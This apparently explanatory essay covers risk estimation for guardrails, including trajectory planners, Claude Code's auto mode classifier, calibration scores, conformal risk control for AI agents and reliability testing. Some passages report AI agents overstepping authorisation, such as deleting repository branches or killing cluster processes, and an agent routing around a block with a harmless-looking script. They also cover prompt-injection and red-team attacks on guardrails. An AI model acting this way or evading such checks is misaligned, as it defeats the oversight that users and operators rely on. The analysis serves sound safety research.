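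The harm comes from a formula fitted to American crash records. It starts with the sudden change of velocity that road user A would undergo in a collision with B:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. For a 1,600 kg car that hits a stationary 80 kg pedestrian at 10 metres per second, Δv is 9.5 m/s for the pedestrian and 0.5 m/s for the car. A second formula converts this into harm:

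H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

The constants c₀ and c₁ come from the crash data, with separate fits for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as cyclists. The constant c_area depends on where the impact lands. The formula estimates the probability of an injury graded at least "serious" on a standard medical scale, so p × H is roughly the chance that this person suffers a serious injury. The planner ignores property damage and deliberately ignores people's age and gender. It also doesn't rank death against lifelong disability.

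The planner scores a whole trajectory by the highest value of p × H at any moment. Adding the values from every moment would overstate the risk, as the union bound does when dangers are correlated, but taking the maximum can understate it. If a trajectory includes ten separate moments of danger, each with a 1% chance of a collision, the total chance of a collision could be as high as 10%, while the highest chance at any one moment is still 1%.

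The planner then applies a threshold, called the maximum acceptable risk. For this purpose it combines the car's own risks from all the other road users, treating them as independent:

R_total = 1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂)…

A trajectory above the threshold is not strictly forbidden. The planner can still use it if nothing better is available, because a car that is already in danger has to do something. Among the acceptable trajectories, it minimises the sum of costs for risk, comfort and slow progress. If there are no acceptable trajectories, it considers only risk. The risk cost has four parts:

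- The average risk over all road users.
- The average difference in risk between pairs of road users, so that nobody has far more than their share.
- The greatest harm that any collision could cause, whatever its probability, raised to a power γ of at least 1.
- A deduction for road users who are responsible for the danger, for example by breaking traffic rules.

Suppose one trajectory gives the car's occupants a risk of 1 in 100,000 and a cyclist a risk of 5 in 100,000, while another gives each of them a risk of 4 in 100,000. The second has a higher average risk, 4 instead of 3, but the difference between the two parties is 0 instead of 4. If the average and the difference have equal weights, the first trajectory's penalty is 7 and the second's is 4. If all other penalties are the same, the planner picks the second, which moves some of the danger from the cyclist to the car's occupants.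 Geisslinger and colleagues don't recommend particular weights or a maximum acceptable risk, which they think should come from a social consensus.

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner, with equal weights, in 2,000 simulated scenarios from the United States, Europe and China. Some were recordings of real traffic and others were dangerous situations designed by hand. The other road users followed fixed paths and didn't react to the car, so the test left out the deduction for responsibility. They compared the planner with a "selfish" one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. Most of the risks were close to zero, so they looked at the 100 highest for each group of road users. Both planners that considered risk reduced it for everyone. The ethical planner put the car at about the same risk as the selfish planner did, but put pedestrians,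 cyclists and other road users at much less.

This comparison is partly circular, because the risk values come from the same model that the planner uses to choose. The simulated accidents are a better check, but they caused about the same total harm to other road users under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. Both explanations seem plausible, so the test shows that the planner redistributes estimated risk but is weak evidence that it prevents injuries.

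Later work has mostly changed the inputs or the criteria. *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) still assigns each road user a risk value and chooses the best-scoring trajectory, but improves the neural network that makes the predictions. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) is about judging trajectories by whether they fit human reasons. Other planners use separate calibration data to set their safety margins.

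### A language model that answers yes or no

A computer command has no mass or speed to put into a formula. In Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic, an AI agent writes software and runs commands on the user's machine. It used to ask for permission before most commands, but users approved nearly all of them, often without much thought. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced *auto mode*, in which another AI model makes these decisions. The launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommended using it only in isolated environments. On 14 August auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An update to that page on 22 October announced that it would become the default in most other Claude apps on the same plans a week later.

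In the system described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, are allowed automatically, as are edits to files in the user's own project. A classifier checks everything else. At launch, this was the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a long set of written instructions. The instructions include more than twenty rules about what to block, such as mass deletion of cloud storage or sending internal data outside the company. They also list exceptions and explain how to tell whether the user has authorised an action.

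The classifier works in two stages. The first is instructed to err towards blocking and answers with a single word, yes to block or no to allow. If the answer is no, the action runs. If it is yes, the second stage reads the same material again, reasons step by step and makes the final decision. Both stages receive only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving something. It also removes the results of earlier commands, which may contain instructions planted by an attacker. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a human has to take over.

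The output is therefore a verdict, not a probability of harm. (A language model does calculate a probability for each possible next word, so there is presumably a number behind the yes. But that number describes the word, and Anthropic doesn't present it as the chance of harm.) The process still has something like a threshold, in the wording of the instructions. The two stages differ only in their final instruction, and this is enough to change both kinds of error:

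| Test | Cases | First stage alone | Both stages | 95% interval, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| Real overeager actions missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% | 8% to 30% |
| Simulated data thefts missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% | 4% to 7% |

The rates are Anthropic's, and the intervals in the last column are calculated from those rates and the number of cases. In an "overeager" action, the agent was trying to help but did more than the user had authorised, for instance by deleting branches of a code repository after a vague request to clean up.

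A miss rate of 17% on 52 cases means nine misses, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 8.2% to 30.3% for the true miss rate. If the true rate were 8.2%, nine or more misses would occur about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 30.3%, nine or fewer would occur about as often. The interval assumes that the cases are independent and representative, which is doubtful. They come from sessions in which an Anthropic employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so harmful actions that nobody noticed are missing.

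The width of that interval matters for a decision. Suppose a guardrail that misses 17% of harmful actions screened the power-grid controller from earlier, at the worse setting where one action in ten million causes a catastrophe. If it missed catastrophic actions at the same rate, the probability of catastrophe per action would fall from 10⁻⁷ to 1.7 × 10⁻⁸, which is still above the break-even point of 10⁻⁸. With a miss rate of 8%, it would fall to 0.8 × 10⁻⁸, and the controller would be worth running. Fifty-two cases are too few to tell whether the guardrail's miss rate is low enough.

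In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated an earlier approval, or a request such as "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), as consent to something much more drastic. Better estimates of harm would not fix this, because the error is about what the user wanted. Anthropic tried rewriting the instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

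Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared it with human reviewers. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, it replaced the text of a permission request with an obviously dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session but only about 5% after fifty or more requests. This is strong evidence that tired people approve too much, although the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also doesn't report how many different commands it used, and repeating a few many times would be less informative than using 1,053 different ones.

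Anthropic's breakdown also allows a rough test of using both checks together. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved. It missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those. If the two made mistakes independently, the testers would have caught about 16. Some commands seem to have been hard for both to catch, so multiplying the two miss rates would underestimate the share that gets past both.

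Anthropic ran or commissioned all of these tests on its own product. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks attacking auto mode with made-up harmful actions. The miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made changes. Some of the attacks came from a set Anthropic never saw, which makes the improvement more convincing. Anthropic says the 7% shouldn't be taken as the miss rate in normal use, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

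### Where a rare catastrophe would enter

| | ACAS X | Trajectory planner | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the probability | Model of aircraft movements and pilots' responses | Predicted position of each road user | No stated probability |
| Source of the severity | Costs chosen and tuned by the designers | Formula fitted to crash records | Written rules about what to block |
| Output | An instruction or silence | The cheapest trajectory | Allow or block |
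| What has to be true | The model includes the ways in which encounters go wrong | Prediction errors follow a bell curve of the right width | A language model can judge both the danger and the user's consent |

The ACAS X model is built to predict the catastrophe itself, which can arise from unlikely movements, such as a pilot descending after an instruction to climb. Dynamic programming accounts for that behaviour in every table entry it affects, but only if the model gives it some probability, however small. The omission of parallel approaches was easy to notice because it caused thousands of extra alerts. An omission that caused missing alerts would be harder to find. Every recorded encounter began with a TCAS alert, so the recordings can't reveal such an omission in situations where TCAS also gave no alert.

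In the trajectory planner, a rare collision lies in the tail of a bell curve, where small errors in the curve can greatly change the estimated probability. Suppose the network predicts that a pedestrian will stay 3 metres from the car's path. With a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the chance that the pedestrian is at least 3 metres nearer than predicted is about 1 in a billion. With a standard deviation of 0.75 metres, it is about 1 in 30,000. Both curves describe small deviations from one expected path, so they may not cover a pedestrian who suddenly runs into the road.

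The planner's scale of harm stops at 1 for each road user, and the formula includes a vehicle's mass but not the number of people in it. A full bus would get the same score as an equally heavy truck with only a driver, so a crash that kills forty people can't dominate the average the way a catastrophe dominates expected harm. The third part of the risk cost gives severe outcomes too much weight because it ignores how unlikely the collision is. With γ equal to 5, a harm of 0.1 shrinks to 0.00001, but a harm of 0.9 shrinks only to 0.59. An average risk of a few in 100,000 would hardly count beside 0.59.

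Auto mode can only deal with a catastrophe that the classifier recognises from its instructions and the context. It has caught some large ones, including one Anthropic describes in which an agent tried to kill processes across about two thousand units of a computing cluster and would have destroyed training runs on hundreds of processors. Anthropic has since told the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside party, even at the user's request, which amounts to a worst-case rule for that kind of harm. The classifier's verdict doesn't include a score, and Anthropic uses its severity scale from 0 to 10 only to grade past sessions. This approach suits obviously destructive commands. But restarting a shared server is almost always harmless, and the classifier has to allow or block it without a number to distinguish a 10⁻⁹ chance of disaster from a 10⁻⁷ one.

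## How can one tell whether the probabilities are right?

No single outcome can show that a stated probability was wrong. If a planner gives an action a 10% probability of harm and the action then causes harm, the estimate may still have been correct. The usual check is to compare many stated probabilities with what happened. This works well for harms that occur every few hundred actions. But for a catastrophe with a probability of 10⁻⁸, a forecast could be wrong by a factor of a thousand and the results would show almost no sign of the error.

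### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

Suppose a guardrail gives each of 1,000 actions one of four probabilities of harm, and every action then runs in a test environment where someone can see its effects.

| Stated probability | Actions | Harmful | Observed frequency | Brier score | Brier score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 500 | 20 | 4% | 0.0388 | 0.0384 |
| 10% | 300 | 45 | 15% | 0.1300 | 0.1275 |
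| 30% | 150 | 60 | 40% | 0.2500 | 0.2400 |
| 60% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 0.2200 | 0.2100 |
| All | 1,000 | 160 | 16% | 0.1069 | 0.1040 |

A *reliability diagram* plots the observed frequency against the stated probability. If the guardrail were calibrated, the four points would lie on the diagonal, but they all lie above it, so the guardrail understates the risk. The *expected calibration error*, the average gap weighted by the number of actions in each row, is 0.045.

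Calibration alone isn't enough. A guardrail that gave every action a probability of 16% would have a calibration error of zero and couldn't tell a safe action from a dangerous one. The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also takes this into account. It is the average of

(p − y)²

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the harm happened and 0 if it didn't. The *logarithmic score* is −ln(p) if the harm happened and −ln(1 − p) if it didn't. Lower is better for both. The constant forecast of 16% has a Brier score of 0.134, which is worse than the guardrail's 0.107 despite its perfect calibration.

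Both scores are *proper*, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they really believe. If the true probability is q and the forecast is p, the expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term on the right remains even when the forecast is perfect. The second term is the penalty for being wrong, and it is zero only when p equals q.

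*Recalibration* corrects the stated probabilities with a rule learned from past outcomes. In the table, the rule would change 2% to 4%, 10% to 15%, and so on. This lowers the Brier score from 0.107 to 0.104 and the logarithmic score from 0.354 to 0.342. It also lowers the calibration error to zero, but only because the rule is tested on the same actions it was learned from, so a fair test needs new actions. For guardrails that can output any probability, a common method is *isotonic regression*, which fits a step function that never decreases as the stated probability increases.

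The improvement in the Brier score is small because most of the score comes from the first term, which recalibration can't change. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, found the same pattern when they applied isotonic regression to failure probabilities for simulated actions of an AI agent. The calibration error fell by 94.5%, but the Brier score fell by only 9.3%. Isotonic regression is also awkward for catastrophes, because it assigns a harm probability of exactly zero to the actions with the lowest risk scores if none of them caused harm in the past. The expected harm of such an action is then zero, however severe the catastrophe.

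Some systems skip recalibration. In *Look Before You Restore*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) built an agent that repairs photographs with 33 tools for removing noise, rain, blur and other defects. Before the agent runs a tool, a neural network predicts the probability that the tool will make the picture worse. They compared 2,147 of these predictions with the real results and found a calibration error of 0.106. About 30% of the actions with the lowest predicted probabilities did harm, which was more than predicted. The Brier score was 0.222, while always predicting the overall harm rate would have scored about 0.25.

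They warn that a predicted 0.2 should not be read as a 20% harm rate, and recommend using the predictions only to rank actions. The ranking has some value, since a harmful action got a higher number than a harmless one 73% of the time. But a rule based on expected harm multiplies the prediction by a severity, so it requires accurate probabilities as well as the right order. When the agent subtracted penalties for predicted harm from each tool's rating, it picked a harmful tool in 30 of 160 cases, compared with 25 without the penalties. The difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the penalties helped.

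### Scores for a one-in-a-hundred-million event

A reliability diagram is almost useless for the power-grid controller from earlier, which takes a million actions a day. If the true probability of catastrophe is 10⁻⁹ per action, 99.9% of days pass without one. If it is 10⁻⁷, about 90% of days still do. Although the controller is profitable at the lower probability and ruinous at the higher one, the observed frequency on most days is zero in both cases.

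The two scores do little better. The penalty for a wrong forecast is (p − q)² under the Brier score. Under the logarithmic score it is

q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

| True probability | Forecast | Brier penalty per action | Logarithmic penalty per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁹ | 9.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ | 8.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁷ |

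In the first row, the forecast of 10⁻⁵ is a thousand times too high, but its expected Brier score is worse than a perfect forecast's by only 10⁻¹⁰. A single catastrophe would give it an advantage of about 2 × 10⁻⁵ over the correct forecast, and it would take 200,000 actions without a catastrophe to cancel that advantage.

The logarithmic score is more sensitive to forecasts that are too high. Each quiet action penalizes the forecast of 10⁻⁵ by about 10⁻⁵ more than the forecast of 10⁻⁸. After 300,000 quiet actions the gap is about 3, so the record is about 20 times (e³) as probable under the lower forecast. Testing without failures relies on the same arithmetic. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones, but neither score can detect them before the first catastrophe, because until then the lower of two forecasts always scores better and a forecast of zero scores best.

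Even with unlimited data, these scores can favor the forecast that leads to the worse decision. The second and third rows of the table show this for the ruinous controller, where the true probability is 10⁻⁷ and the break-even probability is 10⁻⁸. An owner who believes the forecast of 10⁻⁹ runs the controller and loses 900 units per action on average, while one who believes the forecast of 10⁻⁶ correctly switches it off. Yet the forecast of 10⁻⁹ has the smaller penalty under both scores. It is too low by a factor of a hundred, but in absolute terms it is much closer to the truth than the forecast of 10⁻⁶, which is too high by a factor of ten.

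The owner could instead score each forecast by the money that decisions based on it would make or lose. This ranks the forecasts correctly on average, but the average still depends on catastrophes, and the ruinous controller causes only one every ten days.

### Scoring the tail

Many harms, such as floods and trading losses, vary in size, so a forecast gives a distribution of possible losses instead of one probability. People who care about disasters want to know whether the tail of that distribution is right. Jonas Brehmer and Kirstin Strokorb proved in *Why Scoring Functions Cannot Assess Tail Properties* (2019) that expected scores can't show this for a large class of tail properties. One of these is the extreme value index, which describes how slowly the probability of ever larger losses falls. Even if a forecaster reports the entire distribution, a forecast with the wrong index can have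 an expected score arbitrarily close to the best possible.

This can happen, for example, with the logarithmic score, which for a loss that can take any value uses the forecast's probability density at the loss that occurred. Suppose losses follow a distribution with a thin tail, and a forecaster adds a one-in-a-million chance that they come from a second distribution with a much heavier tail. The forecast's density is then at least 0.999999 times the true density everywhere, so its expected penalty is at most −ln(0.999999), or about 10⁻⁶. But far enough into the tail, nearly all the forecast's probability comes from the second distribution, so the forecast of the most extreme losses is completely wrong. Reducing the added chance can make the penalty as small as one likes without changing the index.

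This result is about the shape of the far tail. The Brier score can still evaluate the probability of one specified event, given enough data, but there is too little data for the controller.

Forecasters who are judged only on the occasions when disaster struck do best by predicting disaster every time. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2017), by Sebastian Lerch and colleagues, explains this problem. On such a test, a controller that forecast 100% before every action would get a perfect score, and the correct forecast of 10⁻⁸ would score very badly. Lerch and colleagues discuss weighted scores as an alternative. These give more weight to the region of large losses but also count the occasions when a forecast put probability there and nothing happened. This removes the incentive to raise false alarms, although Brehmer and Strokorb's result still applies to weighted scores.

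*Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) proposes two checks of calibration above a high threshold instead of a single score. The first compares how often the threshold is passed with how often the forecasts imply it should be. If rainfall forecasts imply 40 days with more than 50 millimetres of rain and there are 60, the ratio is 1.5, and the forecasts understate how often heavy rain occurs. The second compares the amount of rain on those 60 days with the amounts forecast. On about 10% of them, or six days, the rainfall should be in the top tenth of what that day's forecast predicted for rainfall above 50 millimetres. Forecasts are *tail calibrated* if they pass both checks in the limit as the threshold rises towards the largest possible value.

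This check is a useful reply to the theorem because forecasts can fail it while passing ordinary calibration checks. So few cases fall in the tail that errors there hardly affect the result of an ordinary check. But once the threshold is so high that too few days exceed it, the tail check relies on extrapolation. That is reasonable for rainfall, since days with 60 millimetres of rain provide some evidence about days with 100, but not for the controller, which has no moderate losses to extrapolate from.

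### Setting a threshold from labelled examples

If the probabilities can't be trusted, a designer can treat them as mere risk scores and choose the guardrail's threshold from examples. *Conformal risk control*, a method from Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues, does this in a way that keeps average harm below a target α. It needs n *labelled examples*, which are past actions with a risk score and a record of whether they were harmful. For any threshold τ, let k(τ) be the number of harmful examples with a risk score of at most τ, which the guardrail would have allowed. The designer picks the largest τ for which

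(k(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 examples and a target of 1%, the guardrail can allow at most nine of the harmful ones. With 98 examples, the left side is 1/99 even if k is zero, which is above 1%, so no threshold qualifies and the guardrail has to block everything.

The proof starts from the extra 1, which counts the next action as harmful and let through. Suppose the designer also knew the next action's label, and picked the largest threshold that allowed harm in at most a share α of all n + 1 cases. This second threshold can't be lower than the first, which was set by counting the next action as a harm whether or not it was one. Now suppose that the n + 1 actions are *exchangeable*, which means that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The next action is then no more likely than any of the others to be a harmful one that gets through, so the probability that it does harm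 under the second threshold is at most α. The same limit holds for the first threshold, because it lets through no action that the second would block.

Nothing in this argument requires the risk scores to be calibrated, or even good. Bad scores only make the guardrail block more harmless actions.

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to AI agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. Before each step, a model called the Guardian takes the user's goal, the screen and the proposed action as input and outputs a risk score between 0 and 1. Steps that score below the threshold run automatically. For the rest, a second model, the Diagnostician, decides whether to stop, ask the user or have the agent reconsider. Both models treat the user's original goal as fixed and any text on the screen as untrusted, so a malicious pop-up can't easily change what counts as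 harmful.

With a target of 5%, the method set a threshold of 0.952. On 1,075 held-out steps, the Guardian let about 90% run, and 2.42% of all steps were both harmful and executed, well within the target. But in a separate comparison of two versions of the Diagnostician, the better version had an executed-harm rate of 5.67% at the same threshold, and 93% of steps ran. Presumably the Diagnostician allowed some harmful steps that the Guardian had stopped. The proof covers only the Guardian's threshold, so the guarantee does not extend to a later component that can overrule the Guardian.

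On a benchmark of 150 harmful phone tasks, with CORA 4.37% of steps were both harmful and executed, compared with 3.58% for AutoGLM, one of the underlying agents, without a guardrail. But more steps ran with CORA (80%, compared with 44% without it), so the result isn't quite as bad as it looks. The paper calls the share of steps that ran the "goal achievement rate", but it doesn't measure whether the agent achieved its goal. Feng and colleagues wrote the benchmark separately from the data that set the threshold, so the two aren't exchangeable and the guarantee doesn't cover the benchmark.

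The target is also weaker than it sounds. Feng and colleagues say that a setting of 1% ensures that at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful, but the proof limits harmful executed steps to 1% of all *proposed* steps. If the guardrail allowed only one step in ten, up to 10% of the steps that ran could be harmful. For very rare harms, the target may not require the guardrail to block anything. If one action in ten million is catastrophic, a guardrail that allows every action meets a target of one in a million.

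### Adding severity

CORA's threshold treats every harmful step alike, whether it sends a message to the wrong person or empties a bank account. CASEL, the system with the recalibrated failure probabilities, also estimates how bad a failure would be on a scale from 0 to 1. It multiplies the two to get expected harm r, then chooses how to handle the action by minimising

γ × r + cost of computation + cost of bothering the user

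where γ is the share of the risk that remains. Running the action directly leaves all of it, an automatic check leaves 42%, a trial run in a sandbox 15%, and a person's approval 4%.

Suppose two actions each have a 20% chance of failing. One is a search with a severity of 0.05, so r, the product of the two, is 0.01. Running the search carries a penalty of 0.01, while an automatic check would carry one of about 0.024, mostly for computation, so CASEL runs the search directly. The other action is an irreversible transfer with a severity of 0.9, so r is 0.18. With the paper's nominal weights, the penalty is 0.18 for running the transfer, about 0.096 for a check, and about 0.061 for asking a person, so CASEL asks a person.

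Zhang, Shen and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 120,000 actions in each of 20 runs. Severe failures occurred in 7.0% of tasks with CASEL and in 14.8% with a guardrail that had the same options and computing budget but ranked actions only by their probability of failure. A simpler guardrail that ranked actions by expected harm had a slightly lower rate than CASEL, 5.8%, but sent 45% more actions to a person. These results support counting severity as well as probability, but the size of the benefit depends on the values of γ, which the researchers assumed rather than measured. When they halved the estimated failure probabilities, CASEL's rate of severe failures rose to 16.6%.

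One negative result is about calibration itself. The authors gave each task a budget for total expected harm, which would have guaranteed a limit if every estimate had been at least as high as the true value. It wasn't for 54% of the actions that ran directly. A calibrated estimate is right on average, so it is too low for many individual actions. (A machine that picks the actions with the lowest estimates will pick many of these.)

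CASEL's threshold also comes with a different kind of guarantee. Conformal risk control limits harm on average, including an average over the sets of examples that the designer might have drawn, so an unlucky set can produce a bad threshold. Zhang, Shen and colleagues wanted a limit ε that holds with 90% confidence for the set actually drawn. They required

average observed loss + √(ln(K/δ) / (2n)) ≤ ε

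where K is the number of thresholds they tried, δ is the 10% chance of error, and n is the number of examples that would run directly. In the simulation the true loss never exceeded the limit.

The method requires a large safety margin. With 40,000 examples, it couldn't certify any limit below 0.014, although the true loss at that setting was only 0.0035. Four times as many examples lowered the limit to about 0.009. Because the margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples, certifying a limit of 10⁻⁶ with the same 20 thresholds would take about 2.6 trillion examples, even if none of them caused any loss. A bound designed for records without any losses would need about five million.

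### A certificate for a hundred steps

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, asks how many examples it takes to certify that the probability of even one violation (an action that breaks a stated safety rule) stays below δ over a task of H steps. The method uses the union bound to allow each step a violation probability of δ/H. It then applies conformal risk control to examples of violations only, which limits the guardrail's miss rate. Unlike CORA's target, this limit can't be met just because violations are rare.

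The guardrail blocks any action whose risk score is at or above a threshold. To find the threshold, the designer sorts the scores of n known violations from lowest to highest and takes the one in position

(n + 1) × δ / H, rounded down

If this is zero, there is no such score and the guardrail blocks everything. Avoiding that takes at least H/δ − 1 labelled violations. For 100 steps and a target of 10⁻⁶, the requirement is

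n ≥ 100 / 10⁻⁶ − 1 = 99,999,999

One person labelling a violation every minute without a break would take 190 years to label a hundred million. Even then, the guardrail could allow only actions with a lower risk score than all of those violations. If the violations are catastrophes, nobody could collect that many.

A designer can reduce the number in two ways. Ray shows that labelling whole tasks instead of single actions removes the factor H, which leaves 999,999 tasks. These can be ordinary tasks, with or without violations, but at 100 steps each they still contain about a hundred million actions. The designer can also use knowledge of how often the agent attempts a violation. The certificate allows for an attempt at every step. If the designer knew that only one step in 10,000 was a violation, a miss rate of 10⁻⁴ would be enough, and this would require only about 10,000 labelled violations.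 But the designer would then need evidence for the one-in-10,000 figure.

Ray also tried the method with 23 language models as judges. The test data contained 97 harmless requests and 35 malicious ones, and each trial used half of them to set the threshold. A target of 5% for a single step needs at least 19 violations, but half of 35 is fewer than that, so all 23 guardrails blocked everything. With a target of 10%, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the violations but blocked 78% of the harmless requests.

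The controller faces the same numbers. Conformal risk control can limit a loss measured in money if the extra 1 in the formula becomes the largest possible loss. To keep the average loss below the controller's benefit of 100 units per action, the designer needs

(total observed loss + 10¹⁰) / (n + 1) ≤ 100

which takes at least 99,999,999 actions without a single catastrophe. That is 100 days of the controller's work, and a controller exactly at the break-even point would get through them without a catastrophe only 37% of the time.

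### When the examples stop resembling the agent

A guarantee of this kind holds on average over all cases. A guardrail with an overall miss rate of 1% could miss 0.1% of harmful emails and 20% of harmful payments, if payments are rare enough. The designer can set a separate threshold for payments, but then needs enough examples of harmful payments to set it.

The guarantee also assumes that actions after deployment resemble the examples. A new app or a redesigned screen can break this assumption. Feng and colleagues suggest giving more weight to examples from apps that are common in deployment, but they don't claim that this restores the full guarantee. Weighting can't help with a kind of catastrophe that is missing from the examples.

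The guardrail can also change what the agent does. An agent that can't delete a database directly may write a harmless-looking script that deletes it, and the script may get a lower risk score than any violation in the examples. Ray proves that records made without a guardrail can't reveal such changes. Suppose two agents take two steps each, and a judge gives every action the same risk score. Both agents are equally likely to propose a violation in the first step. If nothing blocks that step, the second is always harmless, so the two agents produce identical records. After a block, the first agent proposes something harmless, while the second may propose another violation. A guardrail that tolerates no violations has to block the first step for both agents, since the scores don't separate violations from harmless actions. It can then allow the first agent's next step but has to block the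 second agent's, and the designer can't tell from the original records which agent is which.

To see whether this matters in practice, Ray ran a small AI agent on 389 tasks that contained planted malicious instructions, with and without a guardrail. With a strict guardrail, 34 attacks failed that had succeeded without one, but 5 succeeded only with it. With a lighter guardrail, the figures were 29 and 22, so it may have caused nearly as many successful attacks as it prevented.

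The attacks that succeeded only with a guardrail are some evidence that blocking changes the agent's behaviour, but not the proof Ray takes them for, because the agent's results varied between runs anyway. Without a guardrail, 45 attacks succeeded on these tasks in one run and 38 in another. Chance could explain the 5 attacks, and perhaps some of the 22. The mathematical point doesn't depend on the experiment, and it means labelled examples are harder to collect. Examples gathered with the guardrail on show how the agent behaves under the current threshold, and the agent may behave differently once the designer uses them to set a new one.

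## Why can testing alone not show that a catastrophe is rare enough?

A long record without a catastrophe is evidence that catastrophes are rare. But to show that the power-grid controller is worth running, the owner would have to run it for most of a year without a catastrophe. The owner would have to take that risk before knowing how large it is.

### The rule of three

Suppose each action independently causes a catastrophe with probability p. The chance that n actions all pass without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the more surprising a clean record would be, so a clean record counts against large values of p. By convention, statisticians reject any value that would have made the record less than 5% likely. The largest value they can't reject satisfies

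(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*: after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate p is about 3/n. If p were above the bound, n trials without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time. This doesn't mean that p has a 95% probability of being below the bound, because that probability depends on what was believed about p beforehand.

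To show that the controller's probability of catastrophe is below the break-even point of 10⁻⁸, the owner needs 300 million actions without a catastrophe, which takes 300 days at a million actions a day. Conformal risk control needed only 100 days because its guarantee is weaker. With a break-even point of 10⁻⁹, the test would take more than eight years.

| True probability per action | Expected catastrophes in 300 days | Chance of a clean record |
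|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.3 | 74% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 3 | 5% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 | about 1 in 10 trillion |

The test is very good at catching the ruinous controller in the last row, but only after it causes a catastrophe. The test also fails the good controller in the first row about one time in four. After a single catastrophe the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the owner of a good but unlucky controller needs about 470 days of testing in total.

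All of this assumes that the actions are independent and that the test conditions resemble later use. If the controller fails only during heatwaves, 300 million actions in mild weather provide no evidence about that failure, and a summer with two or three heatwaves may provide only two or three independent trials.

### A billion hours without a failure

Aircraft engineers have faced this problem for decades. The usual requirement for civil airliners is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and the computer being tested is only one of many critical systems on board. By the rule of three, showing that the computer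 meets the requirement would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar answer by treating probability as a degree of belief. Suppose an observer starts out thinking that every failure rate is equally plausible, and then watches a program run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it will last at least another t hours is

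t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. An observer would have to see a program run for a billion hours without failing before giving it an even chance of lasting a billion more.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published by Butler and Finelli the same year, uses a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, a single computer would run for over a million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at the same time, the first failure would still take 114 years on average, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

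Butler and Finelli also looked for shortcuts. One was a *reliability growth model*, which extrapolates from the improvement seen as engineers repair the faults that tests reveal. In one experiment, a program's probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to these figures, in which each repair cut the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous value. At ten inputs per second, the target is equivalent to a failure probability of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, which the trend reaches after 23 repairs. But testing reveals the most common faults first, so the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

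Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in test data from a real command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

Redundancy reduces the risk, but experiments have found that it helps much less than it would if programs failed independently. An input that is hard for one program tends to be hard for another, even when the two were written separately. If their failures were independent, two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours would both fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. Measuring how often they actually fail together would again require waiting for an extremely rare event.

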